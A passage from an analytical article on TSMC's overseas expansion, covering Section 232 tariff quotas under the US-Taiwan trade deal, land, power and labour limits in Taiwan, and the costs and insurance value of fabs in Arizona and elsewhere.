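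For TSMC, the most important terms concern duties under Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. While a company is building new chip capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of these duties, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that quota. After construction, the duty-free quota falls to 1.5 times the new plant's capacity, according to C.H. Robinson's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Pact Lowers Tariffs and Expands Semiconductor Incentives*.

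The company's total duty-free supply stays the same when the quota falls. While it builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, it can import the equivalent of 50,000. After the fab reaches full output, it can import 30,000 and make 20,000 locally, for the same total. The agreement therefore rewards investment in the United States and protects exports from Taiwan.

The quota depends on planned capacity, which gives chipmakers a reason to plan large American fabs early. Its value is hard to estimate because it depends largely on how the duties treat chips in finished products, and many of TSMC's chips enter the United States inside servers and phones. The Department of Commerce gave no effective date when it announced the terms. In February, USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirmed that Taiwan would get preferential treatment under Section 232.

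TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona would be 40% of the promised $250 billion if all of it counts towards that total. In his prepared remarks in July, Wei credited American customers and governments for their support but didn't mention the agreement. Customer demand and tariffs also give TSMC reasons to invest, so it is impossible to tell how much it would have invested without the agreement.

### Land, power and labour in Taiwan

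TSMC gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because the engineers who develop a process need to work closely with the fabs that first use it. This helps explain why overseas fabs get established nodes. Taiwan started 3-nanometre production in late 2022, about five years before Arizona and Kumamoto are due to. TSMC is also closing two old fabs in Taiwan, which use 6- and 8-inch wafers, and will use the space for advanced production.

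Wei worries more about electricity than about land. When an analyst asked in January about power for AI data centres, he said, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first." Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and gas-fired plants are its largest source of electricity. In April, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May, only a few weeks away. The company expected no near-term disruption, but its new fabs will need reliable power for decades.

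Labour is a longer-term problem because Taiwan has one of the world's lowest birth rates and a shrinking population. The 13 new plants there will compete for a declining number of young engineers. TSMC can reach more workers by building abroad, but it has to send experienced staff from Taiwan to train them.

### Spreading production or concentrating it

The main arguments for concentrating production in Taiwan are speed and cost. TSMC's researchers, suppliers and most experienced engineers are close to its fabs there, and it can move machines and wafers between neighbouring buildings. American fabs cost more to run, and Wei said in January that TSMC had to meet permit requirements in the United States. Taiwan has also debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs may be.

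One reason to spread production across countries is that Taiwan's output could be lost. Earthquakes are common there, and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. But with about 80% of leading-edge capacity still in Taiwan in 2030, overseas fabs would replace only a small part of the loss. Arizona also needs its own packaging capacity to turn its wafers into finished accelerators. Other risks, such as Chinese export restrictions on rare earths, affect every site. In October TSMC was looking into equipment with fewer rare-earth parts because the restrictions could disrupt supplies, Observer reported.

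Overseas fabs look expensive as insurance for TSMC alone. If they bring in 20% of $275 billion in annual sales, at a gross margin of 45% against 65% in Taiwan, the lower margin costs TSMC $11 billion a year. If production in Taiwan stopped for a year, the overseas fabs would preserve about $25 billion of gross profit. On those assumptions, the insurance would pay for itself only if the chance of such a stoppage were above 44% every year.

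TSMC's customers have much more to lose than TSMC does, because they sell accelerators for far more than TSMC charges to make the processors. That helps explain why American customers and governments press for local fabs.

TSMC's best reason to build abroad is that Taiwan may not have room for all the fabs needed to meet demand. If land or electricity runs short there, TSMC would do much better to fill orders from Arizona at a 45% margin than to lose them. This argument depends on strong demand. If AI spending fell sharply, TSMC would have spare capacity in Taiwan and could make the same chips there more cheaply, but it would still have to pay for its American fabs.
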